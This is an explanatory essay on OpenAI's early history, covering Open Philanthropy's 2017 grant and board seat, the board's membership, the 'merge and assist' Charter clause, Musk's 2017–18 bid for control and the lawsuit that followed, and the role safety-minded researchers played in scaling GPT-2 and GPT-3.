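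Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant was 3% of the $1 billion that OpenAI's backers had committed in 2015, but 23% of the donations that OpenAI raised as a nonprofit, by Hedley and colleagues' count. In October 2017, MIRI got $3.75 million, an eighth as much, for the same length of time, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, more than 33 times the grant. After that, OpenAI could easily do without money from Open Philanthropy, which had been one of its important donors for a little over two years.

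One defender of the grant, who had reviewed messages from the time and talked to Karnofsky, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that OpenAI would certainly have survived without it, most likely by going to investors sooner or getting more from its first donors. Critics answered that a laboratory short of cash might have grown more slowly and had to accept worse terms. If the defender was right, the grant's main financial effect was to let OpenAI remain an ordinary nonprofit for a bit longer.

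### Did OpenAI buy legitimacy, recruits and silence?

In April 2017, Ben Hoffman was already arguing that OpenAI had wanted respectability. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) reasoned that $30 million was so small compared with a billion-dollar endowment that OpenAI must be getting something other than money, which he thought was Open Philanthropy's visible support. Hoffman, a blogger who had once shared a house with Christiano, was not much worried about readers who already followed the subject. He worried that someone deciding a year later where to donate or work would see OpenAI on Open Philanthropy's list of AI safety grants and take it for an endorsement.

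Several commenters disagreed. One said OpenAI had famous founders, plenty of money and all the talent it wanted, and asked for any evidence that it needed Open Philanthropy to make it legitimate. Another noted that donors had only pledged the billion, so $30 million might be a much larger share of the cash OpenAI actually had. Hoffman replied that this would be no better, because Open Philanthropy would then be helping to expand an organisation he believed was making AI more dangerous.

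The later figures support the second commenter. A donor who provides 23% of a charity's donations doesn't need to add prestige to make the gift attractive, so Hoffman's inference from the low price fails. His reply to the commenter still stands, and he had made the case for it in a longer post, *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*. DeepMind had a comfortable lead, he wrote, and could have slowed down to check its work if it came close to something dangerous. A credible rival made that harder, and a rival that published its results would help create more rivals. Hoffman thought it more likely that OpenAI's research had little to do with superintelligence and that the harm would come from drawing money, talent and Karnofsky's time away from groups such as MIRI, but the race was the better prediction.

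The safety community did supply recruits. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, describes people on EA and AI safety forums urging others to work at the big laboratories, especially those that seemed most in need of watchdogs, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. The recruits refilled OpenAI's safety teams after the Amodeis and others left to start Anthropic. 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation that came out of EA, listed OpenAI jobs on its job board, and in 2024 LessWrong users argued over whether it should stop.

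One critic of the job board put the chance that OpenAI had any real safety jobs at about zero, defining a real safety job as one in which any qualified person would advance safety faster than capabilities. A friend of the critic had joined OpenAI after much soul-searching and decided that the work there was good alignment work, but within a few months of leaving was aghast at concerns they had earlier dismissed. The critic allowed that an unusually strategic person might do more for safety at OpenAI than anywhere else, but thought such a person would hear of the company without a job board.

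These recruits are harder to credit to the grant. Amodei and Christiano were at OpenAI before Open Philanthropy made the grant, and the surge that *Gods and Demons* describes came in 2021 and 2022, after the grant's three years had ended. By then GPT-3 had made the danger seem closer, and funding for EA-backed AI safety research had passed $100 million a year, after averaging less than half that over the previous seven years. The grant probably helped make working at OpenAI respectable among effective altruists, but so did the people they admired who already worked there.

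The recruits may well have been worth more to OpenAI than the money. In May 2024 Stephen Fowler argued on LessWrong that nobody involved in recommending the grant should be allowed near decisions about AI safety again. A commenter asked why he was so concerned with $30 million when large numbers of people had spent years working directly on capabilities at OpenAI, which was surely worth far more. The commenter linked the two, because the grant came with a vague endorsement of the "inside game", the strategy of influencing AI companies by working with or for them.

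The weakest part of the charge is that the grant bought the community's silence. Scott Alexander had criticised OpenAI's plans for openness before the grant, Hoffman attacked the grant within weeks, and a participant in the Fowler thread had been arguing publicly against the inside game since 2018. Hoffman did report that he had talked to many people worried about AI risk and found none who would defend the original idea of OpenAI as their own opinion. That suggests that much of the disapproval was never published. But people had various reasons to keep it to themselves. One of Hoffman's readers thought that Musk's status made it uncomfortable to tell him he was wrong. Someone who had been new to the field in 2017 said in the Fowler thread that they would have assumed the respected people behind the grant knew better, and the grant could have encouraged that sort of deference. Some former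 employees had signed agreements not to disparage OpenAI, which had nothing to do with the grant.

Eli Tyre's version of the bargain, in which Altman won over a possible enemy, also fits poorly with how the deal came about. Altman was not yet chief executive. Open Philanthropy wrote that OpenAI first approached it about funding for safety research, and that it then proposed the larger partnership. The defender on the Effective Altruism Forum remembered Altman as friendly about it and quite willing to accept a refusal. It is more likely that OpenAI gained a better reputation from the grant without Altman having planned it.

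### The board before the dismissal

The table follows *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, which Loeber compiled from tax filings and archived web pages the day after Altman's dismissal. Some dates are uncertain because OpenAI did not announce every change and its own lists sometimes conflicted.

| Director | Joined | Left | Reason given for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | December 2015 | February 2018 | Possible conflicts of interest |
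| Sam Altman | December 2015 | On the board until the dismissal | |
| Chris Clark | By the end of 2016 | By February 2018 | None found |
| Holden Karnofsky | March 2017 | Autumn 2021 | His wife was helping to start Anthropic |
| Greg Brockman | By the end of 2017 | On the board until the dismissal | |
| Ilya Sutskever | By the end of 2017 | On the board at the dismissal | |
| Reid Hoffman | March 2018 | January 2023 | Possible conflicts with his investments |
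| Adam D'Angelo | April 2018 | On the board at the dismissal | |
| Sue Yoon | September 2018 | November 2019 | None found |
| Tasha McCauley | By the end of 2018 | On the board at the dismissal | |
| Shivon Zilis | 2019 or 2020 | March 2023 | None found |
| Will Hurd | May 2021 | July 2023 | His presidential campaign |
| Helen Toner | September 2021 | On the board at the dismissal | |

Three of the 13 had clear ties to EA or to organisations that it funded. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy. Toner had worked there before moving to Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Open Philanthropy paid to set up. CNBC's *Sam Altman’s back* describes McCauley as a management scientist at the RAND Corporation and a former chief executive of a company that modelled cities, but she and Toner both sat on the six-person advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which got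 most of its money from Open Philanthropy.

Loeber thought these links were too close for directors who held two of the six votes, and he would have asked McCauley to give up her seat to someone independent. He was at least as critical of D'Angelo, who was building Poe, an AI chat platform that partly competed with OpenAI. One reader objected to his description of the governance centre as "highly ideological".

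Loeber guessed that Karnofsky had picked Toner to take over his seat. Another reader replied that the deal for the seat had covered only the three years of the grant. Karnofsky could have recommended Toner in 2021, but he had no right to appoint her. OpenAI's directors chose new directors themselves, so if the reader was right, Toner joined because the rest of the board, including Altman, accepted her. That looks more like an alliance than a purchase, since the safety community kept a voice on the board after its money had stopped mattering.

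The safety community never had a majority on the board. Karnofsky was one of six directors at the end of 2017. After he left, Toner and McCauley were two of nine. By July 2023 they were two of six, because Reid Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd had left and the remaining directors could not agree on replacements. This raised their share of the votes from 22% to 33%. Loeber thought the dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed. A reader, citing the news site Semafor, added that Altman had forced Hoffman out, which would mean that Altman helped create the small board that dismissed him.

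### The promise to assist a safer rival

OpenAI's Charter promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. This was an unusual promise for a laboratory in a race. The Charter gave a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years as a typical trigger, and left the details to separate agreements. It named no outside judge, so OpenAI would have had to decide for itself whether a competitor was both ahead and trustworthy.

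Dario Amodei took the promise seriously. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published an investigation in The New Yorker that drew on more than 200 pages of his notes from OpenAI. According to passages quoted by the blogger Zvi in *OpenAI #16*, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during the 2019 negotiations with Microsoft. The first was to preserve this clause, which he called "merge and assist", and Altman agreed. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found that someone had added a provision letting Microsoft block OpenAI from any merger. He recalled thinking that 80% of the Charter had just been betrayed. By his account, Altman denied that the provision existed, even when Amodei read it aloud to him, until another colleague confirmed it. Altman says he does not remember this.

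Amodei now runs one of OpenAI's main competitors, and much of the story depends on his notes and memory. The provision he described would also have left part of the promise intact. The Charter refers to assisting a rival and never mentions a merger, so OpenAI could still have stopped training its own models or lent the rival some researchers. But combining two laboratories' staff, models and computers would probably have required the kind of deal that Microsoft could veto, and Microsoft had just invested $1 billion in OpenAI and had little reason to let it stop competing.

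Another clause in the partnership would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traced that clause from 2019 until it apparently lapsed in April 2026. The negotiators had therefore kept some of the Charter's concerns in view, though they took more care to keep AGI out of Microsoft's licence than to protect OpenAI's freedom to join a rival.

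OpenAI continued to cite its promise to step aside. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) lists the clause among the features meant to give the company the right incentives. In June 2025 Altman wrote that the "takeoff" towards superintelligence had started. Farrow and Marantz thought this was arguably the moment for OpenAI to start working with its competitors, but it kept competing with them, including Anthropic, which Amodei had founded on the claim that it took safety more seriously. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026) found no mention of stepping aside in the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026. OpenAI did say in them that it expected to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further.

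### Votes and working influence

OpenAI's directors had formal power through their votes on its structure and on who ran it. Working influence, by contrast, means affecting how much money and computing power a team gets, whether a product is judged ready to launch, and who hears about problems in time to act. The directors with ties to the safety community had this formal power, but there is much less evidence that they had working influence.

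Karnofsky seems to have voted against the capped-profit company. According to the New Yorker passages in Zvi's post, he objected that the plan badly undervalued the nonprofit, and notes from the time record him voting no. A lawyer for the board warned that a dissent might be "a flag to investigate further", and the minutes then recorded an abstention, apparently without Karnofsky's consent. OpenAI gave the magazine the minutes and said several employees remember him abstaining. In either case, the director Open Philanthropy had placed on the board to oversee governance did not support the biggest change to OpenAI's governance, and the change went ahead.

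The best evidence on budgets concerns Sutskever, who was both chief scientist and a voting board member. In mid-2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a new "superalignment" team, which he led with Jan Leike. Four people who worked on the team or closely with it told The New Yorker that the team got between 1% and 2%. When Leike complained, Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told him that the promise had never been realistic. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. Some of the shortfall may date from after the dismissal. Still, if a founder with a board seat could not get his team the computing power it had been promised, an outside director who visited once a week was unlikely to do better.

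When Open Philanthropy announced the grant, it asked how it would know whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. It has never given the public much of an answer. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the grant's defender said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to think about them, but added that a single director's effect is hard to prove. Another user remembered someone saying that the seat had led to good changes that she could not describe because of a confidentiality agreement. These accounts may be fair, but outsiders cannot check them.

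The strongest defence of the seat is that it was worth having for an emergency. One commenter in the Fowler thread pointed out that when the board dismissed Altman, prediction markets gave a substantial chance that he would stay dismissed, and that nobody would then have called the grant's effect on governance disappointing. Another thought that $30 million was still not obviously a bad price for a seat at what became the leading AGI company. This commenter believed that losing the seats ruined the investment, and was surprised by how little effort had gone into keeping them.

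But directors can't use their votes well in an emergency they don't know about, and OpenAI's directors depended heavily on Altman for information. He had told Brockman and Sutskever that he would resign as chief executive if they both asked. All three confirm this, though Brockman calls the arrangement informal, and the board was alarmed when it later found out. Microsoft also released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. Altman did not mention this in many hours of briefing the board, according to the New Yorker report, and McCauley learned of it only because an employee pulled her aside as she was leaving a meeting.

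## Who stopped Elon Musk from taking control of OpenAI in 2017 and 2018?

Karnofsky had been on OpenAI's board for only a few months when its founders began to argue over whether Elon Musk should control it. Ngo guessed in 2024 that safety people and the rest of OpenAI had joined forces against Musk. If they did, that would be the strongest sign of a shared power base. In the emails and notes now public, the people who resisted Musk's terms were Sutskever, Brockman and Altman. Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that no one person should have absolute control of AGI, which is an argument about safety, but ambition and money also mattered to all three men. There is no record of Amodei, Christiano or Open Philanthropy taking part.

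Most of this evidence comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Habryka, Ngo's opponent in the 2024 exchange, collected the emails for LessWrong in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. OpenAI had published some of them in its defence, choosing ones that hurt Musk's case. The most candid source is Brockman's private journal, which Musk's lawyers obtained and revealed in January 2026.

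### Musk's terms

By the summer of 2017 OpenAI needed far more computing power than donors seemed likely to pay for. Sutskever wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and thought that AGI could ultimately be built with less than $10 billion of hardware. In July Musk told Brockman that a nonprofit had been the right structure early on but might no longer be, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed. On 11 August an OpenAI system beat the best human players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that the win was "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step.

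Musk and the others therefore agreed on having a for-profit company but disagreed about who would run it. According to OpenAI (2024), Musk demanded a majority of the shares, control of the company and the post of chief executive. He wanted between 50% and 60% of the equity. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) adds that he wanted to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, that not having full control had hurt him before, and that he surprised the others by talking about his children controlling AGI. Those details come from Musk's opponents.

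In an email of 13 September, Musk proposed to appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but he expected this to change quickly as the board grew to 12 or 16 members. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him 25% of the votes, which he called the least he would be comfortable with. He wrote that "we should probably lose" if everyone else they had invited onto the board was against them.

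Musk could still have kept control under this plan, because a new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors. On a board of seven, any two of his four appointees could have blocked every new director and kept his majority indefinitely. Musk may well have meant to let the board grow, but the others would have had to trust him to do it. Two days after the email, his wealth manager registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., to be OpenAI's new form.

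### The refusal

Brockman and Sutskever had raised the problem in August with Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI. She reported that they would not negotiate on one point, "an ironclad agreement to not have any one person have absolute control of AGI". They seemed willing to give Musk nearly full control for the first two or three years if power was then certain to be spread more widely. Musk found this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company.

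Sutskever and Brockman nearly gave in anyway. On 19 September they considered making a final commitment, but the next day Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of them both, with the subject line "Honest Thoughts". They admitted that they had kept quiet for fear of losing Musk as a partner. Musk said he did not want to control the final AGI, they wrote, but the negotiation had shown that absolute control was extremely important to him. For instance, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, even though he said he hated the job. They did not believe that their freedom to resign would restrain him, because once OpenAI was close to AGI the company would matter more than anyone in it. Musk had feared that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship". They shared that fear, and thought it foolish to build a structure that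 would let Musk create one.

Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough. He said he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to staying, because otherwise he was "just being a fool" paying for their start-up. Altman answered that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit.

In early October, by OpenAI's account, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that commitment would mean giving Musk two more board seats, promising not to quit for some time, and agreeing not to poach staff. They considered these terms but never accepted them. A few weeks later Musk began to argue that OpenAI should become part of Tesla. In his notes from 6 November, Brockman wrote that he and Sutskever would most like a for-profit company with suitable controls, then a well-funded nonprofit, and then to leave and start something of their own. They preferred even the nonprofit to joining Tesla.

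The three men also discussed removing Musk from the board. Altman preferred to keep him and "not go to war". Brockman testified at the trial that he and Sutskever had decided against removing Musk because, although it felt right for the mission, it felt wrong personally, according to Elizabeth Lopatto's report from the courtroom for The Verge.

### The Tesla proposal and Musk's departure

Over the winter the founders looked for money elsewhere. One idea was an initial coin offering, in which OpenAI would sell digital tokens to raise $10 billion. OpenAI maintains that Musk agreed to this in mid-January 2018 and then changed his mind. On 31 January he wrote that he would not support it, because everyone involved would lose credibility, and that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google".

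Later that day Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI whom Musk had recruited to Tesla, sent Musk the fullest case for a merger. He suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI and might even be sufficient, so he thought OpenAI needed an income on Google's scale. He argued that developing its own product would take years and distract the researchers, while Tesla already had the cars, the onboard computers and the internet connection. If OpenAI helped Tesla achieve full self-driving in two or three years, car sales could pay for the research. Karpathy also warned that a poorly funded laboratory that published its results might be helping Google for free. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right".

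Brockman had already told Musk he wanted a major expansion of OpenAI itself, and OpenAI says its team did not want to work at Tesla. On 20 February Musk held a farewell meeting with the staff. He encouraged them to keep seeking billions of dollars a year and said he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, which he thought was the only place that could get that much. The founders had refused to give Musk control, but they did not force him out. More than a month after the meeting, Zilis had to remind him that he was still technically a director and should send Altman a one-line resignation.

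### What the jury decided in 2026

Musk claimed in his lawsuit that Altman and Brockman had betrayed the charity to which he had given $38 million. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, a jury of nine found on 18 May 2026 that he had sued too late. The jurors were unanimous and deliberated for less than two hours, according to Ostrovsky (2026) in Time. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was only advisory, but that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding and dismissed the claims.

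The Decoder (2026) found that the jurors had answered only the verdict form's questions about the time limit and never got to the allegations themselves. They did not decide whether anyone had deceived Musk in 2017, or whether Altman had promised him that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, which the judge had said in January a jury must settle (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Won’t Shake Musk’s Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says*, 2026). Musk announced an appeal. Tom's Hardware reported that the judge suggested he would find it difficult because the jury had decided a question of fact, not law.

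Altman and the other co-founders say that Musk knew of the for-profit plans all along, according to PBS. The emails support this for the summer and autumn of 2017, when Musk himself wanted a for-profit company and registered one. Their claim is less clearly right for the months that followed. In November, Brockman wrote in his journal that Musk could "correctly" accuse them of dishonesty, because they still wanted a for-profit company and meant to leave him out of it. He also thought it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it. Swift (2026), in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, expected such entries to cause a major problem for OpenAI at trial. OpenAI says Brockman was worrying about a promise he might make to Musk, which he and Sutskever then decided not to make. That explanation fits the surrounding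 entries, but no jury has ruled on it.

### Fear, ambition and money

Sutskever had the clearest safety motive. On a call with Musk that September, he suggested that the new company's mission could be to reduce existential risk by building "friendly AGI", a phrase that echoes Yudkowsky's "friendly AI". In "Honest Thoughts" he admitted that he and Brockman had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. They had not pressed Musk about control because they thought their shares were good enough. Money therefore seems to have been a reason for Sutskever to accept Musk's terms, and he resisted when he began to think about what control of AGI would mean.

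Brockman had a financial reason to resist Musk's control. In a journal entry reproduced by the technology site 3DTested, he called the situation "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. He then asked himself, "Financially, what would take me to $1B?" He thought Musk's terms would destroy both their ability to choose and "the economics". In January 2018 he wrote to Musk that OpenAI's biggest tool was the moral high ground, and that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He was then trying to keep a rich donor who feared AI, but he had nobody to persuade in his journal, so the journal is the better guide to what he wanted for himself. It doesn't show that he was lying about the danger, since he could have both feared an AGI dictator and wanted a billion dollars.

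Altman's motives are the hardest to make out, because most of what we know comes from other people. Sutskever and Brockman credited him with holding firm on the long-term control of AGI when they were ready to ignore it. In the same email they asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, complained that his stated reasons kept changing, and asked how AGI was connected to his political goals. According to the New Yorker investigation quoted by Zvi, Altman had made a secret deal with the two of them to get the title, in return for the promise to resign that later alarmed the board. This looks like ambition, but there is little sign that he was after money, and he told Musk in 2022 that he had never had equity in OpenAI. Zvi, who distrusts Altman on much else, thinks Altman's account of the break with Musk is more accurate than Musk's.

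### Did the safety community take part?

Karnofsky is mentioned only once, in a third-hand account. On 22 September 2017, two days after "Honest Thoughts", Zilis told Musk that, according to Altman, "Holden" (who must be Karnofsky) was "irked by the move to for-profit" and had perhaps offered more money if OpenAI stayed a nonprofit, but had not firmly committed. Altman suggested a figure of $100 million.

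Karnofsky was therefore objecting to the for-profit company, which Musk, Brockman and Sutskever had all wanted. We have no record of what he thought about Musk being in charge. His offer could still have weakened Musk's position. Musk told Brockman that autumn that he had provided 70% of the cash donations, and Brockman thought OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018. Another $100 million would have covered at least two-thirds of that without Musk. But the full amount cannot have arrived, because OpenAI raised $130.5 million as a nonprofit, and subtracting Musk's $38 million and Open Philanthropy's original grant leaves only $62.5 million.

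Karnofsky also had a vote. If the six people who were directors at the end of 2017 were all on the board by early November, removing Musk would have taken four votes. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had three, so they would have needed either Karnofsky or Chris Clark, the OpenAI employee. That would have been an obvious time to seek an alliance with the safety community, but there is no sign that anyone approached Karnofsky before they dropped the idea of removing Musk.

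In January 2018, Altman warned Musk that some of OpenAI's safety team had "a lot of concerns" about the coin offering. Altman did not name them, but Amodei and Christiano both worked on safety at OpenAI and may have been among them. The coin offering was a way to raise money without Tesla, so opposing it, if anything, made it harder for OpenAI to do without Musk.

The emails are mostly between Musk, Zilis and the three founders, so they would not include what the researchers said to one another. The researchers knew about the dispute, since Altman complained that Brockman and Sutskever told the whole team too much. Some may have urged the founders to hold out. Ngo's guess could be right in that sense, but nobody has produced evidence for it.

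The safety community's ideas had reached the founders, however. In January 2016 somebody sent Musk an essay by Scott Alexander against making AI open, and Musk forwarded it to the other founders. Sutskever replied that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. If such views are enough to make Sutskever a safety person, then Ngo was half right. But the argument that Sutskever and Brockman used against Musk need not have come from the safety community. Musk had complained to Brockman in February 2016 about DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy", and a year and a half later Brockman and Sutskever made the same complaint about him.

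## Did safety-minded researchers build GPT-2 and GPT-3, and why?

Dario Amodei does not appear in the surviving record of the fight over Musk, but he was central to the work that made OpenAI powerful. He ran OpenAI's safety team, pushed for the larger model that became GPT-2, and then designed and led the research on GPT-3. Ngo's 2024 claim that safety-minded people did OpenAI's best capabilities work is right about who led GPT-3 but less accurate about everyone else. Many of the people who invented and built these models had no known connection with safety research, and one of OpenAI's best-known safety researchers opposed scaling up GPT-2.

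### Who did what

GPT-2 and GPT-3 are language models, programs trained to predict the next word of a text. Researchers measure their size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a summary of a discussion among researchers, reports that GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, while GPT-3 had 175 billion and was trained on 570 gigabytes. Some of the researchers in the discussion found it remarkable that new abilities had come merely from more parameters and more data.

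The table combines the credits in OpenAI's publications with Ngo's account in *What just happened?*. Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021, so his account of the earlier years is second-hand.

| Work | Who led it | Safety researchers' part |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | Mainly Alec Radford and Ilya Sutskever | None known |
| GPT-2 (February 2019) | Radford and Jeffrey Wu head the list of authors | Amodei pushed to scale it up; Geoffrey Irving supported him; Paul Christiano was opposed |
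| Scaling-laws paper (January 2020) | Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish | Amodei gave guidance throughout |
| GPT-3 (May 2020) | Amodei | Amodei designed it and helped to build it; Irving and Christiano had taken part in early discussions of scaling |

The GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), lists 31 authors and describes each one's contribution in unusual detail. Amodei "designed and led the research". He also helped to write the training software and run the experiments in pre-training, the main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. But Radford had first shown that a language model could pick up a task from a few examples, GPT-3's most striking ability, and Sutskever had argued early on for making such models large. Engineers who specialised in computer chips and clusters made it possible to train the model.

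The statement lists tasks rather than teams, so we can't determine from it exactly how many of the 31 worked on safety. Wu, who worked on GPT-2, the scaling-laws paper and GPT-3, was one of the researchers Ngo later knew as motivated by alignment. Jack Clark, Amanda Askell and others studied misuse and bias, which OpenAI counted as policy. GPT-3 can look like a safety project if their work is counted as safety, though few besides Amodei were alignment researchers. He had also become a vice-president by then, and probably could not have directed so much of OpenAI's computing power from the safety team alone.

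### Why size became a source of power

OpenAI had good reason to expect GPT-3 to work before it paid for the training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models, the largest with about 1.5 billion parameters, and measured each one's loss. Loss is a score for how badly a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It fell along a smooth curve as the models grew:

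L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss and N is the number of parameters, and the formula applies when the model has plenty of data. Doubling N cuts the loss by about 5%. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.30, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among about ten equally likely tokens. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, it gives 1.60, or a choice among about five. The GPT-3 figure was an extrapolation, since GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than any model in the study, but the trend largely held.

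With a formula like this, a laboratory could plan to improve its models by spending more money, where before it had mostly depended on finding better ideas. Kaplan and colleagues found that details of a model's design, such as whether it was deep or wide, mattered very little within reasonable limits, while size, data and computing power mattered a great deal. They also calculated that a laboratory with ten times the computing power should make its model about 5.4 times larger but use only 1.9 times as much data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the building of very large models such as GPT-3 to this advice. DeepMind researchers later argued for putting a much larger share of the computing budget into data.

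The returns from making models larger also diminish, which favours whoever is richest. Going from GPT-2's size to GPT-3's cut the predicted loss by 30%. By the same formula, cutting it by another 30% would take a model with about 20 trillion parameters. GPT-3 needed several thousand petaflop/s-days of computing, compared with tens for GPT-2. Few universities could afford that, and a small nonprofit that worked only on safety couldn't.

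Publishing the formula also gave competitors all this information. Ngo at first cited the paper as proof that Amodei would not hold back even work that obviously sped up AI. He retracted this after commenters said that OpenAI had withheld the paper for about six months, and one reported hearing from a well-placed source that Amodei had opposed its release. Ngo had inferred Amodei's support because he was the senior author, and was still puzzled that a team could publish against its leader's wishes. We don't know who decided to publish it.

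### The safety case for making models larger

Amodei said he pursued scaling because safety researchers needed better models to work with. In 2019 he told the journalist Karen Hao that OpenAI wanted people to be able to give feedback to a language model and have "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences" with it. Ngo quotes this from Hao's *Empire of AI*. GPT-2 was nowhere near good enough for this. When OpenAI tested it on summarising news articles, its summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

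Irving, who wanted to train models by having them debate each other, gave a similar account to Sebastian Mallaby for *The Infinity Machine*, a book about DeepMind that Ngo also quotes. The safety researchers had struggled to get language models to follow instructions. "Then we were like, OK, let's just make the language models stronger," Irving recalled. Researchers learn very little from testing a supervision method on a model that can't understand what people say if the method depends on that understanding.

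A belief about how AGI would arrive motivated this work. Around 2018 Amodei wrote a long, unreleased document arguing that progress toward AGI would come largely from applying enormous computing power. If he was right, the large language models of 2019 were precursors of AGI, and researchers could learn things from them that would still matter later. He told Hao that nobody knew what AGI would look like or when it would come, so OpenAI looked for systems that presented some of the same difficulties, hoping to be ready for "the bigger leagues".

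Hao objects that this reasoning takes AGI's arrival for granted. She argues that OpenAI's money, ideology and leadership produced the race to build giant models, and that no other organisation could have started it. Ngo thinks she goes too far, because computing power was getting cheaper anyway and someone would eventually have tried. But even if Ngo is right, OpenAI could still have made large models arrive sooner, which would weaken Amodei's argument.

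Defenders of scaling had two answers to that. The first was the old hope that a careful laboratory with a lead could set the terms for everyone else, or slow down when it needed to. Ngo believes that Amodei, who led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips, also wanted to extend OpenAI's lead over China. This strategy depended on rivals staying behind, but Irving, a safety researcher, helped one of them catch up. He moved to DeepMind in 2019, knowing that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times the size of GPT-2. According to Mallaby, he could not tell his new colleagues this outright, but he urged them to take language models more seriously. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model.

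The other answer was that training large models early would reduce what safety people call an overhang, the unused computing capacity that builds up when chips improve but nobody trains large models. Once someone used that capacity, AI might advance so far within months that there would be no time to study the dangerous stage. If it were already in use, later progress would have to wait for new chips. Christiano made arguments of this kind. Ngo replies that safety people applied the idea to whatever they already wanted to speed up, and assumed that some other shortage would slow things down later. Investors have since put large sums into chips as well.

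One commenter on *What just happened?* defended a narrower version. Early scaling brings every stage of AI forward, but the world then has fewer chips at each stage, so reaching the next one takes longer. The extra months might come just when researchers have nearly dangerous systems to study. This argument is coherent, but it supports scaling only if the gain outweighs the years lost beforehand. It also depends on scaling not attracting so much investment that the chips arrive early too, which is hard to believe after ChatGPT.

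### Christiano's dissent and Ngo's charge

Mallaby writes that Amodei, Irving and Christiano all favoured the aggressive scaling that set off the race. Christiano has told Ngo that he didn't support scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo believes Christiano opposed it inside OpenAI. The GPT-3 paper thanks Christiano, but that doesn't contradict his account, since he could have discussed the plan without supporting it.

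Christiano's case counts against treating the safety community as a single actor. He shared much of Amodei's picture of the future. He thought AGI might well come from existing methods, with no deep new insight into intelligence, and he wanted alignment research to prepare for that. But he evidently didn't conclude that OpenAI should hurry to build larger models. Amodei did, and he had the authority to act on it. A safety researcher's views therefore shaped what OpenAI built, as we would expect if OpenAI and the safety community shared a power base, but they prevailed over another safety researcher's views.

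Outsiders were unlikely to learn of the disagreement. Ngo searched for public criticism of OpenAI from Christiano's years there and found none, only an endorsement of the safety team. He thinks people who admired Christiano's work took his presence at OpenAI as a reason to trust the company's whole strategy. Ngo says he and most other alignment researchers at OpenAI were no better at criticizing the company publicly.

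Ngo argues more broadly that the safety case for scaling was largely rationalisation. He points out that a far-sighted person who cared only about capabilities would have done much the same things in much the same order. Alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic helped to scale language models and then trained them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some had defended language models as safer than systems built around reinforcement learning, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Ngo thinks anyone who sincerely feared reinforcement learning would have been reluctant to pioneer its use on language models.

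Sam Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check, wrote the most substantial reply in the comments. Marks would have made many of the same choices as Christiano, so he takes the charge personally and seriously. He wrote that if those choices had made the world worse, he ought to change his own. But he thought Ngo had counted the downsides of alignment work and assumed that its benefits were close to nothing. Today's systems mostly don't cause havoc when they could, and they write out much of their reasoning in ordinary language. Marks thought that building AI from language models had probably helped with both. He conceded that the overhang arguments looked bad or half-baked in retrospect.

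Other commenters doubted that self-deception was needed to explain what happened. One argued that people disagreed about the facts. Someone who expects AI systems to do most of the alignment research will be less troubled by better AI than someone who expects humans to do it. The same commenter estimated that the safety community had sped up AI by at most two to four years in total. Another remembered Amodei discovering machine learning, staying up late to write code and remarking that he could be really good at it. This commenter thought that was a more believable motive than arcane theories about overhangs.

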